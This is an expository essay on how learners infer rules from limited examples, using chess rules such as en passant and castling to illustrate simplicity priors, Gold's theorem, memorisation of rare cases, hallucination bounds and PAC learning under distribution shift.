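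### Why a preference for simple rules drops rare exceptions

Many learners choose the simplest rule that fits. One way to make this precise is to count the bits needed to write down each rule and list the observed cases it gets wrong, then pick the rule with the smallest total.

Take some invented numbers. A watcher has a rule for pawn captures that leaves out en passant, and adding the missing clause would cost 40 bits. Without it, the watcher must list each en passant capture separately, at 15 bits apiece. (Fifteen bits can single out one move among 32,768, or about 400 games.)

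| En passant captures seen | Cost without the clause | Cost with the clause |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 bits | 40 bits |
| 1 | 15 bits | 40 bits |
| 2 | 30 bits | 40 bits |
| 3 | 45 bits | 40 bits |

A clause for the exception is worth adding to the rule only once the learner has seen the exception three times. After one or two sightings, the learner has the exception on record but leaves it out of the rule.

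Bits also translate into odds if each extra bit halves a rule's initial probability. The 40-bit clause then starts at about a trillion to one against, and each sighting multiplies its odds by 32,768. The odds are still about a thousand to one against it after two sightings, but 32 to one in favour after three.

If a learner has to see a rule three times instead of once, the sample sizes worked out earlier roughly double. For a 95% chance of seeing it three times, the learner needs about 6.3/r games instead of 3/r. That means about 420 games instead of 200 for en passant, which occurs in one game in 67, and about 13,400 instead of 6,400 for promotion to a bishop on Lichess.

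A clause for an exception that never appeared in the sample would complicate the rules without improving their fit to the sample, so this learner never guesses one. That is usually sensible, because people could imagine an enormous number of exceptions, and nearly all of them are false. But the learner's rules will be too regular wherever the true rules have exceptions that its sample missed.

A deeper objection is that the bit counts depend on the language the learner writes its rules in. Someone who already knows another game with en passant might need only 10 bits to say "en passant applies here too", and would adopt the clause after seeing one such capture. The usual reply is a theorem that switching between two general-purpose languages changes the length of any description by at most a fixed number of bits, so enough evidence will outweigh the choice of language.

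Muhlstein (2020), in *The Relativity of Induction*, accepts this theorem but shows that the fixed number can be as large as one likes. For any finite set of rules that fit a finite sample, and any ordering of those rules, some language ranks them by length in that order. No language is simplest in itself, because each comes out simplest when it is used to describe the others. Muhlstein concludes that a learner's idea of simplicity reflects earlier learning, its own or its designer's. This matters most for rare exceptions, because thousands of bishop moves will outweigh almost any reasonable difference between languages, but when a rule has been seen only once or twice, the language may determine whether the learner adopts it.

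Muhlstein suggests that the argument may not apply to problems like chess, where the possible rules can be specified in advance. That helps a programmer who has read the Laws and can choose a suitable set of candidate rules, but it doesn't help the watcher in the club, who hasn't read them.

### When every example is a legal move

A watcher at a chess club has a further handicap, because the sample contains only legal moves. This leaves room for two opposite errors.

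A cautious learner forbids anything it cannot prove is allowed. Researchers in automated planning build such learners on purpose, because a robot's plan fails if one of its steps turns out to be impossible. The learner in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* (2017), like the one in *Learnability*, starts by assuming every possible requirement, then drops any that a successful action violates. The action may have no real requirements, but a plan that meets unnecessary ones will still work. After watching one game, such a learner would allow castling only when every piece is where it was when a player castled in that game.

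Such a learner never permits an illegal move, as long as it can express the true requirements. But it rejects en passant captures until it has seen one. There are also requirements that no safe learner of this type can learn, and *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (2023) gives "x is at most y" as an example.

A liberal learner assumes that anything not proven forbidden is allowed. It sees players castle in thousands of chess games and concludes that castling is legal whenever neither the king nor the rook has moved and the squares between them are empty. But castling is also illegal if the king is in check, or if it would cross or land on a square that an enemy piece attacks. The learner therefore permits castling through check, and no legal game will ever show that this is wrong.

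A learner can also keep both readings. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) uses a *version space*, the set of all requirements that fit the examples, from the strictest to the loosest. If they all give the same answer for an unseen case, that answer is correct, provided the true requirement is in the set. The learner can also detect when they disagree, and could then ask for the answer instead of guessing.

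A learner can't conclude that a move is illegal because players never make it, since players also avoid legal moves that are bad. In chess, a thousand strong players might never leave their queen where a pawn can take it and they get nothing in return, even though the rules allow it.

A move's absence from the games is some evidence about the rules if the learner knows how the players choose their moves. In the blog post *Automatically deriving the rules of chess*, kenta (2014) finds it hard to imagine that a computer could discover the ban on castling through check from games alone, but suggests a way. If the players never miss a short forced win, and in some position castling through check would have given checkmate or escaped it, their failure to castle suggests that they weren't allowed to. Random play would also be informative. With about 30 legal moves in each position, a random player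 would pass up a particular legal move in 90 consecutive positions less than 5% of the time. Ordinary club players are neither perfect nor random, so it is harder to infer the rules from the moves they don't play.

In particle physics, the cautious assumption works well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a method by the computer scientist Oliver Schulte for finding conservation laws. It looks for laws that permit every observed particle reaction and rule out as many unobserved ones as possible. On the known data, its predictions agree exactly with those of the laws physicists use, such as the conservation of electric charge. A possible reaction will generally show up if physicists run enough experiments, whereas a legal chess move may never appear because it loses.

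### Gold's theorem and characteristic samples

In 1967, E. Mark Gold gave the problem of learning from positive examples its classic mathematical form. His learner receives an endless sequence of examples and, after each one, guesses which formal language, or set of strings of symbols, they describe. It succeeds if, after some finite time, its guesses are all the same and all correct. The examples can come from a *text*, which lists only strings that belong to the language, each at least once, or from an *informant*, which also presents strings that don't belong and labels which are which. According to Gold's abstract in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, an informant is enough for learning the large class of context-sensitive languages, but a text isn't enough even for the much simpler class of regular languages.

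Suppose the candidates are one infinite language and all of its finite subsets. An adversary repeats a single string until the learner guesses the language that contains only that string. The learner must eventually make this guess, because that language could be the target. The adversary then adds a second string and repeats the two until the learner guesses the language that contains just those two, and so on. If this continues forever, the adversary lists the whole infinite language and the learner changes its guess infinitely often. A learner that guesses the infinite language early avoids this problem, but if the target is finite, no example will ever show that the guess is wrong, because every string in the target also belongs to the infinite language.

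The theorem became prominent in debates about how children learn to speak, since they apparently hear few explicit corrections. Some philosophers and linguists concluded from it that children must have innate knowledge of language, but Johnson (2004) notes that views differ on what the theorem shows.

Chess is still learnable, because there are finitely many positions and moves, and so finitely many possible rules about which moves are legal. With finitely many candidates, a learner can always choose a rule that allows every move it has seen, such that no stricter candidate also allows them all. If it keeps doing this, it will eventually reach the correct rule. This assumes that every legal move eventually appears in the examples, and a learner that treats all the possible rules as candidates would need to see every legal move in every position.

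With fewer candidates, a much smaller set of examples can be enough. A *characteristic sample* is a set of examples that suffices for a given learner to identify a rule, and to keep to it whatever further correct examples it sees. Suppose the watcher considers only three rules for castling:

- **Narrow:** only on the king's side, and never through check.
- **True:** on either side, but never through check.
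- **Broad:** on either side, even through check.

If the watcher always picks the narrowest rule that fits, a single queenside castling is a characteristic sample for the true rule, because it eliminates the narrow one. A watcher that prefers the broadest rule can't learn the true rule from legal moves alone, but a single castling through check labelled "illegal" is enough. In general, a learner that prefers narrow rules needs a counterexample to every candidate narrower than the true rule. If one of those counterexamples is rare, the learner will need a large sample to get it, however common the others are.

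Producing valid strings is easier than identifying the language they come from. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) changed Gold's task so that the learner only has to produce new strings that belong to the language, not name it. They proved that some learner can eventually do this for every countable list of candidates, including lists where Gold's task is impossible. The learner can't simply take the first candidate that fits. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) explains that this method gets stuck permanently if a language that is too large comes before the true one in the list.

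Their learner keeps its output valid by narrowing it, and may leave out most of the language. According to *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026), Kleinberg and Wei later found a way to produce only valid strings and still cover a substantial share of the language. The 2026 paper itself argues that a learner needs to produce some invalid strings to achieve broad coverage, though it can make them rare. Similarly, a chess player who has never heard of en passant can still make only legal moves, but an arbiter has to know the rule to judge other people's moves.

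### Programs that learned games by watching

Researchers have built programs for this task since at least the 1980s, and many of these programs received more help than a spectator gets. For *Inductive general game playing* (2019), Cropper, Evans and Law assembled 50 games, including checkers and Sudoku, and generated up to 1,000 random plays of each. The learners had to write logical rules for which moves are legal, how the position changes, when the game ends and who gets what score. They had what Gold called an informant, because the data listed every legal move for each position and a learner could safely treat all other moves as illegal.

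The best program, a version of a system called ILASP, reached 86% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on true statements and on false ones) but got only 40% of the tasks entirely right. A simple method that finds the five most similar positions and takes a vote reached 80% balanced accuracy but got only 19% of the tasks entirely right. That method can't extend a pattern to anything new. If its examples showed rooks moving along the a-file and the b-file, it would still predict that a rook can't move along the c-file.

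The programs often failed because they ran out of time, but some failures were due to gaps in the sample. A game called Untwisty Corridor is a clear example. No position in its training data was the end of a game, so ILASP inferred that the game never ends. The test data contained an ending, and every program scored 50% on that task.

Another program, Metagol, produces a rule only if it fits every example. Cropper and colleagues point out that a simple rule might cover 99% of the examples while the last 1% needs a complicated one, in which case Metagol returns nothing. When they gave it a random selection of the examples instead, its balanced accuracy rose from 69% to 76%. Leaving out some of the awkward cases probably helped, because a missing exception lowers an average score only slightly.

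*Inducing game rules from varying quality game play* tested whether the choice of players affects what programs learn. For 36 of these games, it trained each learning program on eight plays by random players, by the strong program Sancho, or by both. Random players rarely finished a game before the move limit, so the programs learned that a game ends when the move counter reaches its maximum. This rule was right for nearly every random game but wrong for the games that Sancho won early. The experimenter dropped that task from the comparison. On the remaining tasks, ILASP's balanced accuracy stayed between 71% and 73% whichever players it learned from, and no difference between training sets was statistically significant. This isn't strong evidence that the players don't matter, because the programs had only 15 minutes per task and ILASP ran out of time when given 16 plays.

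A learner can also fill gaps with rules from a game it already knows. In *Chess Revision*, Muggleton, Paes and colleagues (2009) gave a program the complete rules of ordinary chess and had it revise them to fit three variants, using five illegal moves for each legal one. The training games lasted at most 20 moves and included no pawn promotions, so the program never corrected the rule about where promotion happens for the variant with a nine-by-nine board. Its measured accuracy was still 100%, because the test games contained no promotions either.

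### When the guess comes out right

Björnsson's 2012 program shows how a learner can be right about moves it has never seen. It describes a move as a series of steps, each landing on an empty square, a friendly piece or an enemy piece. For each type of piece, it starts with a diagram that permits exactly the moves in the record. It then merges parts of the diagram to make it smaller, keeping the result only if it still fits the data. When a merger turns a chain of steps into a loop, the diagram lets a rook slide any distance, even if the record only shows rooks sliding one, two, three and four squares.

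Björnsson's program could learn how every piece moves in three simplified games from 50 games between random players, if the record listed all the legal moves in each position. When the record showed only the move played, Björnsson used 1,000 games, and the program learned the chess pieces but not the checkers pieces, because their chains of jumps were too varied for the record to cover. In a chess-like game, it took about 13 games on average to record enough variety in the knight's moves. The bishop's moves took about 140 games on average, and 448 in one trial.

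The program had only the played moves to learn from, so it needed a way to decide which unseen moves to accept. It removed one step at a time from the unseen move and checked that each of the shorter moves was in the record. A bishop or queen capturing from one corner of the board to the opposite one crosses six empty squares and takes a piece on the seventh. Some of the 1,000-game records had no such capture but did contain a six-square capture and a six-square slide, so the program correctly accepted the longer capture.

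The learner guessed correctly because it had already learned the parts of the unseen move from common moves, and the true rule combined them in the usual way. Preferring a short description helped here, but it would have hurt if the rule had been an exception. Björnsson had also removed the irregular rules beforehand. The simplified chess had no castling, en passant, promotion or two-square pawn move, and a king could move into check. *The GRL System* (Gregory, Schumann and colleagues, 2016) later extended the approach to moves in which pieces interact.

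The same reasoning helps the chess watcher. Someone who has seen a pawn become a bishop once, on the last move of a game, can still predict how the new bishop would have moved. But the prediction depends on which parts the learner uses. If the watcher treats castling as a single jump, castling through check looks like any other castling. If the watcher treats it as two ordinary king steps, and has noticed that kings never step onto an attacked square, they will correctly conclude that castling through check or into check is illegal. They will still wrongly conclude that castling out of check is legal, because a king in check may normally step away.

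## What should a learner do with a case it has seen only once?

At a rate of one en passant capture in 67 games, someone who reads the records of 100 games has about a one-in-three chance of finding exactly one. Suppose a learner who doesn't know the rule is reading someone else's records and finds a game in which a pawn captures by moving diagonally onto an empty square. Either chess has a rule the learner hasn't met, or the person who kept the record made a mistake. The learner can store the capture as legal or discard it as an error, and either choice could be wrong.

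The traditional advice in machine learning was to discard a case seen only once, because a learner that fits every accident of its sample tends to do worse on new cases. Modern neural networks, however, often get 95–100% of their training examples right, including mislabelled ones, while getting far fewer new examples right. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) offers an explanation of why fitting the training examples this closely can be the best policy.

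### Why discarding singletons costs accuracy

Feldman's model divides cases into many kinds, which he calls subpopulations, such as photographs of one bird species taken from below. All cases of a kind have the same answer, and in the basic version the learner can't work out the answer for one kind from the others. The learner knows how frequencies are spread overall, but not how common any particular kind is.

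In a sample of n cases, a kind much more common than 1/n will usually appear several times, so a case seen only once probably belongs to a kind with a frequency of about 1/n or less. If the frequency is about 1/n, storing the answer makes the learner right about roughly 1/n of all future cases. If it is far lower, storing the answer gains almost nothing. The learner can't tell which is true from a single sighting, so to keep the useful answers it has to store the nearly useless ones too.

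In one of Feldman's examples, with n set to 1,000, half of all cases belong to 500 kinds that each have a probability of one in a thousand, and the other half to 500,000 kinds that each have a probability of one in a million. A sample of 1,000 will contain about 184 singletons from the first group and 500 from the second. Only the first group's singletons, 27% of the total, are worth storing, but their kinds make up 18.4% of future cases. If the answers are yes or no and the learner guesses at random instead of storing these singletons, it loses about 9 percentage points of accuracy. Storing the 500 useless ones uses memory but doesn't lower accuracy.

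Feldman's general result, when the labels are correct, is

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of singletons the learner gets wrong).

The lowest achievable error is that of the best possible learner with the same sample. The factor τ₁ is the average frequency of a kind, given that it appeared exactly once. If α is the frequency of a randomly chosen kind, then

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)].

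Feldman works this out for a standard long-tailed distribution, Zipf's law, in which the i-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 kinds and a sample of 50,000, τ₁ is about 0.47/n and about 17% of the sample consists of singletons. If there are ten equally likely answers, a learner that guesses on the singletons gets nine-tenths of them wrong, which adds 0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9, or about 7 percentage points, to its error. Even the best learner has an error of about 15%, because by the Good–Turing estimate about 17% of new cases will be of kinds absent from the sample, and it has to guess their answers.

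When every kind is either common enough to turn up many times or rarer than about 1/(2n²), a learner can ignore every case it has seen only once and lose at most about 1/n in accuracy. So the argument holds only if the long tail includes kinds with frequencies near 1/n, and very rare kinds alone aren't enough.

Feldman also allows for wrong labels. The added error from ignoring a singleton is then multiplied by a margin, the probability that its recorded answer is right minus the probability of the most likely alternative. If the odd pawn capture is 80% likely to be genuine, the margin is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the watcher should still store it. But if the sample contains many other cases of the same kind, the learner can infer the right answer from them, and memorising the odd one out can do harm. For example, a record of a knight moving three squares in a straight line conflicts with thousands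 of ordinary knight moves.

En passant is harder to classify. If the watcher groups it with other pawn captures, it looks like a mistake, because thousands of those captures were made differently. Nothing in the sample contradicts it if the watcher treats it as a separate kind of move. Feldman notes that kinds depend on how the learner represents its cases and needn't match human categories, so the watcher can't use his theorem to choose between the two groupings. Seeing the move again in an unrelated game would help a great deal, because two people rarely make the same mistake.

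### A test on photographs

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on image classifiers. They defined the memorisation of a training example as

Pr[correct on the example when it is in the training set] − Pr[correct when it is left out].

A value near 1 means that networks get the example right only if they have trained on it. Leaving out one image at a time would have taken millions of training runs, so the researchers instead trained each network on a random 70% of the data. They trained 2,000 networks for ImageNet, a large photo collection, and 4,000 for CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes. Each image was missing from about 30% of the runs, so they could compare networks that had trained on it with networks that had not.

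About 32% of the ImageNet training images had a memorisation value of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered accuracy on new images by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of randomly chosen images lowered it by 2.6. The difference is modest, but removing the memorised images should have done no harm if they had all been noise.

The stronger evidence comes from pairs of individual training and test images. Feldman and Zhang looked for memorised training images that each raised accuracy on a particular test image by at least 15 percentage points. In CIFAR-100 they found 1,015 such pairs involving 888 test images, 774 of which were paired with only one training image. Removing the training images in these pairs reduced overall accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Accuracy on the 888 test images fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall drop. The theory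 predicts this result if lone examples represent rare kinds.

Some of these pairs are artefacts. Those with the highest influence were almost always near-duplicates or photos from the same series, which are common in CIFAR-100. But more than 80% of the pairs had lower influence, and most of those showed similar-looking objects from different sets of photos.

### Rare or wrong?

The memorised images also included mislabelled ones and outliers. In their survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) criticise research that treats atypical and wrong examples alike. A photo of a lobster against a cluttered background and a photo of a crab labelled "lobster" are both hard to fit, but the first needs better features and the second a corrected label. They also point out that Feldman's argument assumes a low rate of noise. Their distinction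 is sound, but it doesn't refute Feldman, because his learner has only the sample and would need further information, such as a second look at the photo, to tell atypical examples from wrong ones.

*Long-Tail Theory under Gaussian Mixtures* (Bolatov, Tezekbayev and colleagues, 2023) works out a simple case based on film reviews. Each review's score is its number of positive phrases minus its number of negative ones. Positive reviews cluster around one positive score, and most negative reviews cluster around the negative of that score. A minority of negative reviews, full of ironic praise, cluster around three times the positive score. A learner that can draw only one dividing line gets nearly all of this minority wrong. If half of all reviews are negative and 10% of those are ironic, its error rate is about 5% however well separated the clusters are. A learner that can fit a third cluster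 can get its error rate close to zero.

They contrast this with earlier studies in which each class is a single cluster with some wrong labels mixed in. In those studies, learners that ignore the mislabelled examples do at least as well as learners that memorise them. However, their own result is better evidence about the ability to represent an exception than about cases seen only once, because the minority supplies about 350 of the 7,000 training examples in their standard experiment.

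The need to memorise can also vary within one model. Diffusion models learn to remove noise from images at many noise levels. *Does Generation Require Memorization?* (2025) argues that the model has to fit the only example of a rare kind at low noise, where that example is still distinct from the others, but does not need to memorise it at high noise, where the kinds blur together.

### Facts that no rule predicts

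Knowing the birthdays of a thousand chess players doesn't help anyone work out the next player's. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* distinguishes arbitrary facts like these from facts that follow from rules. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extend that paper's result on how often a language model will make false claims about such facts. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

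In their model, each question has one correct answer, drawn at random and independently of all the others. The training data contain no errors and either give the correct answer or say "I don't know". The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by N, the number of training examples. With a probability of at least 99%,

error ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − γ.

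Here E is the smallest number of wrong answers for any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The term γ measures miscalibration by comparing how much probability the model and the training data give to the answers the model rates above a certain threshold.

If 20% of the birthdays are singletons and the model is perfectly calibrated, the bound is about 19% for a billion training examples but less than 8% for a million. For 10,000, it falls below zero and is uninformative. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated learner whose error is at most slightly above the singleton rate, so the bound is nearly tight when the training set is large.

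The learner in this argument remembers every fact it has seen, even once, so it does not get the singletons themselves wrong. The singleton rate matters because it is the Good–Turing estimate of how often a question concerns an unseen fact, and a calibrated model guesses on those questions.

A model can avoid such errors by answering "I don't know" to every question it hasn't seen answered. But that reply will then be more common in its output than in the training data, so γ rises by about as much as the singleton rate and the bound no longer guarantees any errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining, the first stage of training, keeps γ small because it rewards a model for matching the probabilities in its text. The theorem therefore applies to models fresh from pretraining, but Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that all language models must hallucinate.

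Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but common tests discourage it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so guessing could only raise a model's score. They propose telling the model in advance about a penalty for wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one earns one, answering raises the model's expected score only when it is more than 90% sure.

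### How often a fact has to appear

Real language models don't remember everything they have seen once. In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) trained small models on ordinary web text mixed with invented biographies of 20,000 people. Each person's details appeared between 1 and 256 times, in varied wording. The models rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer. Most of the measured rise in recall came between about 10 and 100 appearances.

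They also found that average performance can hide a loss of rare facts. Models trained with a less precise 4-bit number format needed about 1.5 times as many appearances of a fact to reach the same recall, although their overall loss (the usual measure of how badly a model predicts text) was only about 2% higher.

*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) reports a similar curve for invented facts in models with 360 million parameters. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose quickly over roughly the first 300 appearances of a fact and levelled off at around 1,000. Both experiments used models far smaller than those in general use, so the counts may differ in larger models.

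Larger models recall more. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, checked whether the references were real, and scored accuracy from 0 to 1. In the middle of that range, scores were about 0.22 higher for a Llama model ten times as large, and about 0.08 higher, across model families, for a topic with ten times as many publications. The number of publications is a rough proxy for how often a given reference appeared in a model's training data. Together with model size, it explained 60% of the variation in scores among 16 models of known size.

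*LMEnt* (2025) tracked facts through the training of a billion-parameter model and found that the model recalled frequent facts better, but that frequency alone didn't determine what it learned and forgot. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) warns against counting a fact's appearances only up to the model's first correct answer, because the model may answer wrongly later in training.

Models can also lose a fact after learning it. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), models that continued training on new documents learned little about rarely mentioned entities, and what they did learn soon faded. In one run of 100 passes over the same documents, recall peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed, while the model's predictions of the text kept improving. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) found that whether a model kept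 an earlier fact depended mainly on how the experimenters taught it later facts. In 54 cases the model failed every question about a fact it had learned from repeated statements, but some trace of the fact remained. The original statement typically kept 69% of the probability it had gained in training.

These results don't contradict Feldman and Zhang. An image classifier usually goes through its training set many times, so it has many chances to learn a picture that appears only once in the data. Language models train on much of their text only once or a few times.

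### When one example can be enough

A learner can only memorise a birthday, but it may be able to extend a single example of a rule to cases it hasn't seen. To do that, it has to know which features of the example matter. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2021) studies tasks in which the members of a group share certain features and vary at random in the rest. With only one example from a group (a singleton), a learner can't tell the shared features from the random ones. The paper proves that any learner with close to the best possible accuracy on these tasks must store much of the information in most of its singletons, including details that turn out to be irrelevant.

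Someone who has seen one en passant capture and knows nothing else about chess is in the same position. They have to write down everything, because the file, the colour of the pawn, the move number or the position of the queens might matter. Brown and colleagues assume that the groups are independent, so nothing learned from one helps with another. In chess, however, a learner can already see from common moves that colour and file seldom affect how a piece captures.

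Treating related cases as one rule can greatly reduce the number of examples a learner needs. In chess, en passant covers 28 different captures, 14 for each colour. If all 28 are equally common, a learner that treats each as a separate fact needs about 12,000 games for a 95% chance of seeing them all. A learner that recognises them as one move needs to see only one, which takes about 200 games.

In *Long-Tailed Learning Requires Feature Learning*, Laurent, von Brecht and Bresson (2022) prove a similar result for artificial sentences. Each word belongs to a concept such as dairy, meat or vegetable, and the order of the concepts determines the sentence's category. A learner might see "cheese, butter, lettuce, chicken, leek" once and then have to classify "butter, yogurt, carrot, beef, lettuce", which has the same pattern but a different word in every position. If common sentences have taught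 it which words belong to the same concept, the single example is enough. In a version with 150 words, five concepts and 1,000 categories, any method that compares sentences using features fixed in advance gets more than 98.4% of such cases wrong. That figure is an average over all possible ways of grouping the words, so a designer who already knew the right grouping could do much better.

*Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) found that a language model can first memorise associations by rote and then learn, through further training, what the memorised relation means. A single memorised association and one prompt could be enough for the model to generalise.

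Concepts and memories are hard to separate in real networks. Feldman and Zhang kept the features of a fully trained network and retrained only its last layer on random subsets of the data. The number of CIFAR-100 images with a memorisation value above 0.25 fell from 18,099 to 38. They concluded that most of the memorising had already happened in the features, so a network's "concepts" may include traces of individual rare pictures.

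Even a learner with the right concepts may not be able to work out a whole rule from one example. Someone who has seen one en passant capture may correctly extend it to every file and both colours, but still believe that the right to capture lasts for the rest of the game instead of one move. As with castling through check, watching legal games alone can't correct this mistake.

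## What must stay the same in the world for a learned rule to remain roughly correct?

In *Probably Approximately Correct* (2013), Valiant names two conditions that a learner relies on whenever it generalises. The first is invariance, which means that new cases come from the same source as the sample. A chess player who had learned the en passant rule perfectly in London would still have been wrong in Naples in 1808, where it didn't apply. The second is learnable regularity, which means that the correct rule belongs to a limited set that the learner can search with the time and computing power it has.

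### An urn with five kinds of marble

Valiant illustrates both conditions with a small version of his urn. It holds marbles of at most five kinds, in unknown proportions, and somebody draws 100 at random, putting each one back. If a kind makes up at least 5% of the urn, the chance that it never turns up is at most

0.95^100 ≈ 0.6%.

At most five kinds each make up 5% or more of the urn, so the chance of missing any of them is at most 3%. There is therefore at least a 97% chance that every unseen kind makes up less than 5% of the urn. At least one kind has been drawn, so at most four are unseen, and together they make up less than 20%.

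The person drawing marbles doesn't need to know the proportions, or even what the five kinds are. But the calculation requires a limit on the number of kinds, and it no longer applies to the next marble if someone swaps the urn after the hundredth draw.

The 20% bound is very loose. If four kinds together made up a fifth of the urn, the chance of missing all four would be 0.8^100, or about one in five billion. Counting sets of kinds instead of single kinds gives a tighter bound. Five kinds can form only 32 different sets. A set that makes up at least 7% of the urn has at most a 0.07% chance of going entirely unseen, and 32 times that is about 2.3%. So with the same 97% confidence, the unseen kinds make up less than 7% of the urn. The same argument, applied to candidate rules instead of sets of marbles, proves the basic theorem of PAC learning.

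### The theorem for a finite list of rules

Let H be the set of candidate rules and |H| their number. Call a candidate bad if its chance of being wrong on a new case is greater than ε. The proof bounds the chance that a bad candidate fits the whole sample. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) explains the proof for readers outside the field.

1. A bad candidate is right about any one case in the sample with a probability below 1 − ε. Its error concerns new cases, so this step needs an unchanged distribution to carry the figure over to the sample.
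2. It is right about all n cases with a probability below (1 − ε)^n. Multiplying the chances needs independence.
3. There are at most |H| bad candidates, so the chance that at least one of them fits the sample is below |H|(1 − ε)^n. This step needs a limited set, because an endless list of candidates would leave the total without a bound.
4. Since (1 − ε)^n is at most e^(−εn), the chance is at most δ whenever

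n ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

With that many cases, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every candidate that fits the sample has an error of at most ε, so the bound holds whichever one the learner chooses. The proof doesn't require the target rule to be in H, but if it isn't, there may be no candidate that fits the sample and so none to which the guarantee applies.

For a numerical case, suppose that 30 yes-or-no features describe each attempt to castle, such as whether the king has moved, whether it is in check and whether it is raining outside. A candidate rule lists the features that must be present and those that must be absent. Each feature is required, forbidden or ignored, which makes 3³⁰ candidates, or about 206 trillion. For ε = 5% and δ = 1%,

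n ≥ 20 × (33.0 + 4.6) ≈ 752.

*Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space*, a section of the textbook on computational agents quoted earlier, gives this figure and compares it with the one for a learner that allows every possible rule on 30 features. The bound for that learner is about 14.9 billion examples, which is about 14 times the 1.07 billion different cases that exist. By contrast, squaring the number of candidates in the shorter list wouldn't double the sample.

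Many useful lists of rules are infinite, such as all rules of the form "yes if the number lies between a and b". For these, theorists replace ln|H| with a measure based on the VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension, which is the largest number of cases to which the candidate rules can give every possible combination of answers. The VC dimension of intervals is two, because some interval produces each of the four combinations for two points, but no interval contains the outer two of three points and leaves out the middle one. Aaronson notes that if the VC dimension is infinite, there is some distribution for which no finite sample is enough.

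### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem limits only the total error, so the learner can still miss a rare rule. With the 752 castling attempts, the error can be as high as 5%. If 1% of attempts involve castling through check, the learner may get every one of them wrong and still be within that limit.

ε must be smaller than r to rule out complete failure on a rule of frequency r. If each case is a whole game, and there are again 206 trillion candidates and δ is 1%, the theorem requires about 79,700 games for promotion to a bishop, which occurs in one game in 2,121. Someone who only wants a 99% chance of seeing that promotion needs about 9,800 games. The larger sample covers every way a candidate could be wrong that often, including ways nobody has thought of.

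For a watcher who sees only legal moves, the rule "every move is legal" has zero error by the theorem's standard. It becomes useless only when the watcher starts work as an arbiter and beginners propose illegal moves.

Even with enough examples, a learner may be unable to find a rule that fits them. Aaronson describes work by Kearns and Valiant on learning the rules of a regular language (a very simple kind of formal language) from random strings marked as grammatical or not. Any efficient way to find rules that fit the strings would also give an efficient way to break widely used codes such as RSA. If these codes are secure, some rules take too much computation to find, however many examples there are. Valiant's second condition therefore covers the search for a rule as well as the number of candidates. Servedio adds that the rule must contain some regularity, since nobody can learn to predict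 labels that come from fresh coin tosses.

### When some cases become more common

Invariance almost never holds exactly, and the guarantee can survive some change. Suppose that the right answer to each case stays the same, and that no case becomes more than C times as common as it was in training. The error in deployment is the total probability of the cases that the learner gets wrong. If each of those probabilities grows at most C-fold, so does their sum:

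deployment error ≤ C × training error.

Stalemate is a draw that occurs when the player to move isn't in check but has no legal move. Suppose it matters in 0.1% of the cases a watcher sees among masters, and in 5% of cases at a children's tournament. Here C is 50. A watcher who has missed only this rule has an error of 0.1% among masters and 5% at the children's tournament, which is the largest error the bound allows.

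If a watcher is wrong in 1% of cases among masters, including every stalemate, the bound gives 50%. The true figure is about 5.9%, because the watcher's other mistakes haven't become more common. If the watcher knows the stalemate rule and the whole 1% comes from other cases, the error falls slightly. The bound is so high because it allows for all the learner's mistakes being in the cases that have become more common.

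A learner who expects a shift like this can prepare by training to an error of at most ε/C, which takes C times as many examples. In the castling calculation, a C of 50 raises the number of examples from 752 to about 37,600.

A single case that never occurred in training makes C infinite, even if it is very rare in deployment. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, avoid this by using a quantity called the weight ratio. With D for the training distribution and D′ for the deployment distribution, it is

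ρ(ε) = the lowest value of Pr_D[E] / Pr_D′[E], over all events E with Pr_D′[E] ≥ ε.

An event here is any set of cases. The sample has to grow by a factor of about 1/ρ(ε). Suppose that 1% of children's cases are positions of a kind that masters never reach, while everything else keeps its relative frequency. With ε at 5%, the worst event combines this 1% with another 4% that did occur in training. That makes ρ about 0.81, so the sample only has to grow from 752 to about 930. The learner may be wrong about the new positions, but 1% is within the 5% tolerance. If they made up 5% of cases or more, ρ would be zero and the theorem would give no guarantee for any sample size.

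In practice the value is usually zero, as Aaronson and colleagues acknowledge, because deployment often brings cases unlike any in the sample. In their example, a program learns to distinguish cats from dogs using photographs whose top-left pixel always happens to be red. A photograph with a yellow pixel there is new in a strict sense, but nobody expects the program to fail on it.

They explain this by looking at the features that a rule uses. If neither the target rule nor the learner's rule depends on the pixel, its colour can change in any way without affecting the guarantee. More generally, the guarantee carries over whenever the joint distribution of the features that either rule uses is the same in training and deployment. Someone who learned chess by watching games in a club with wooden pieces can therefore judge games in a park with plastic ones.

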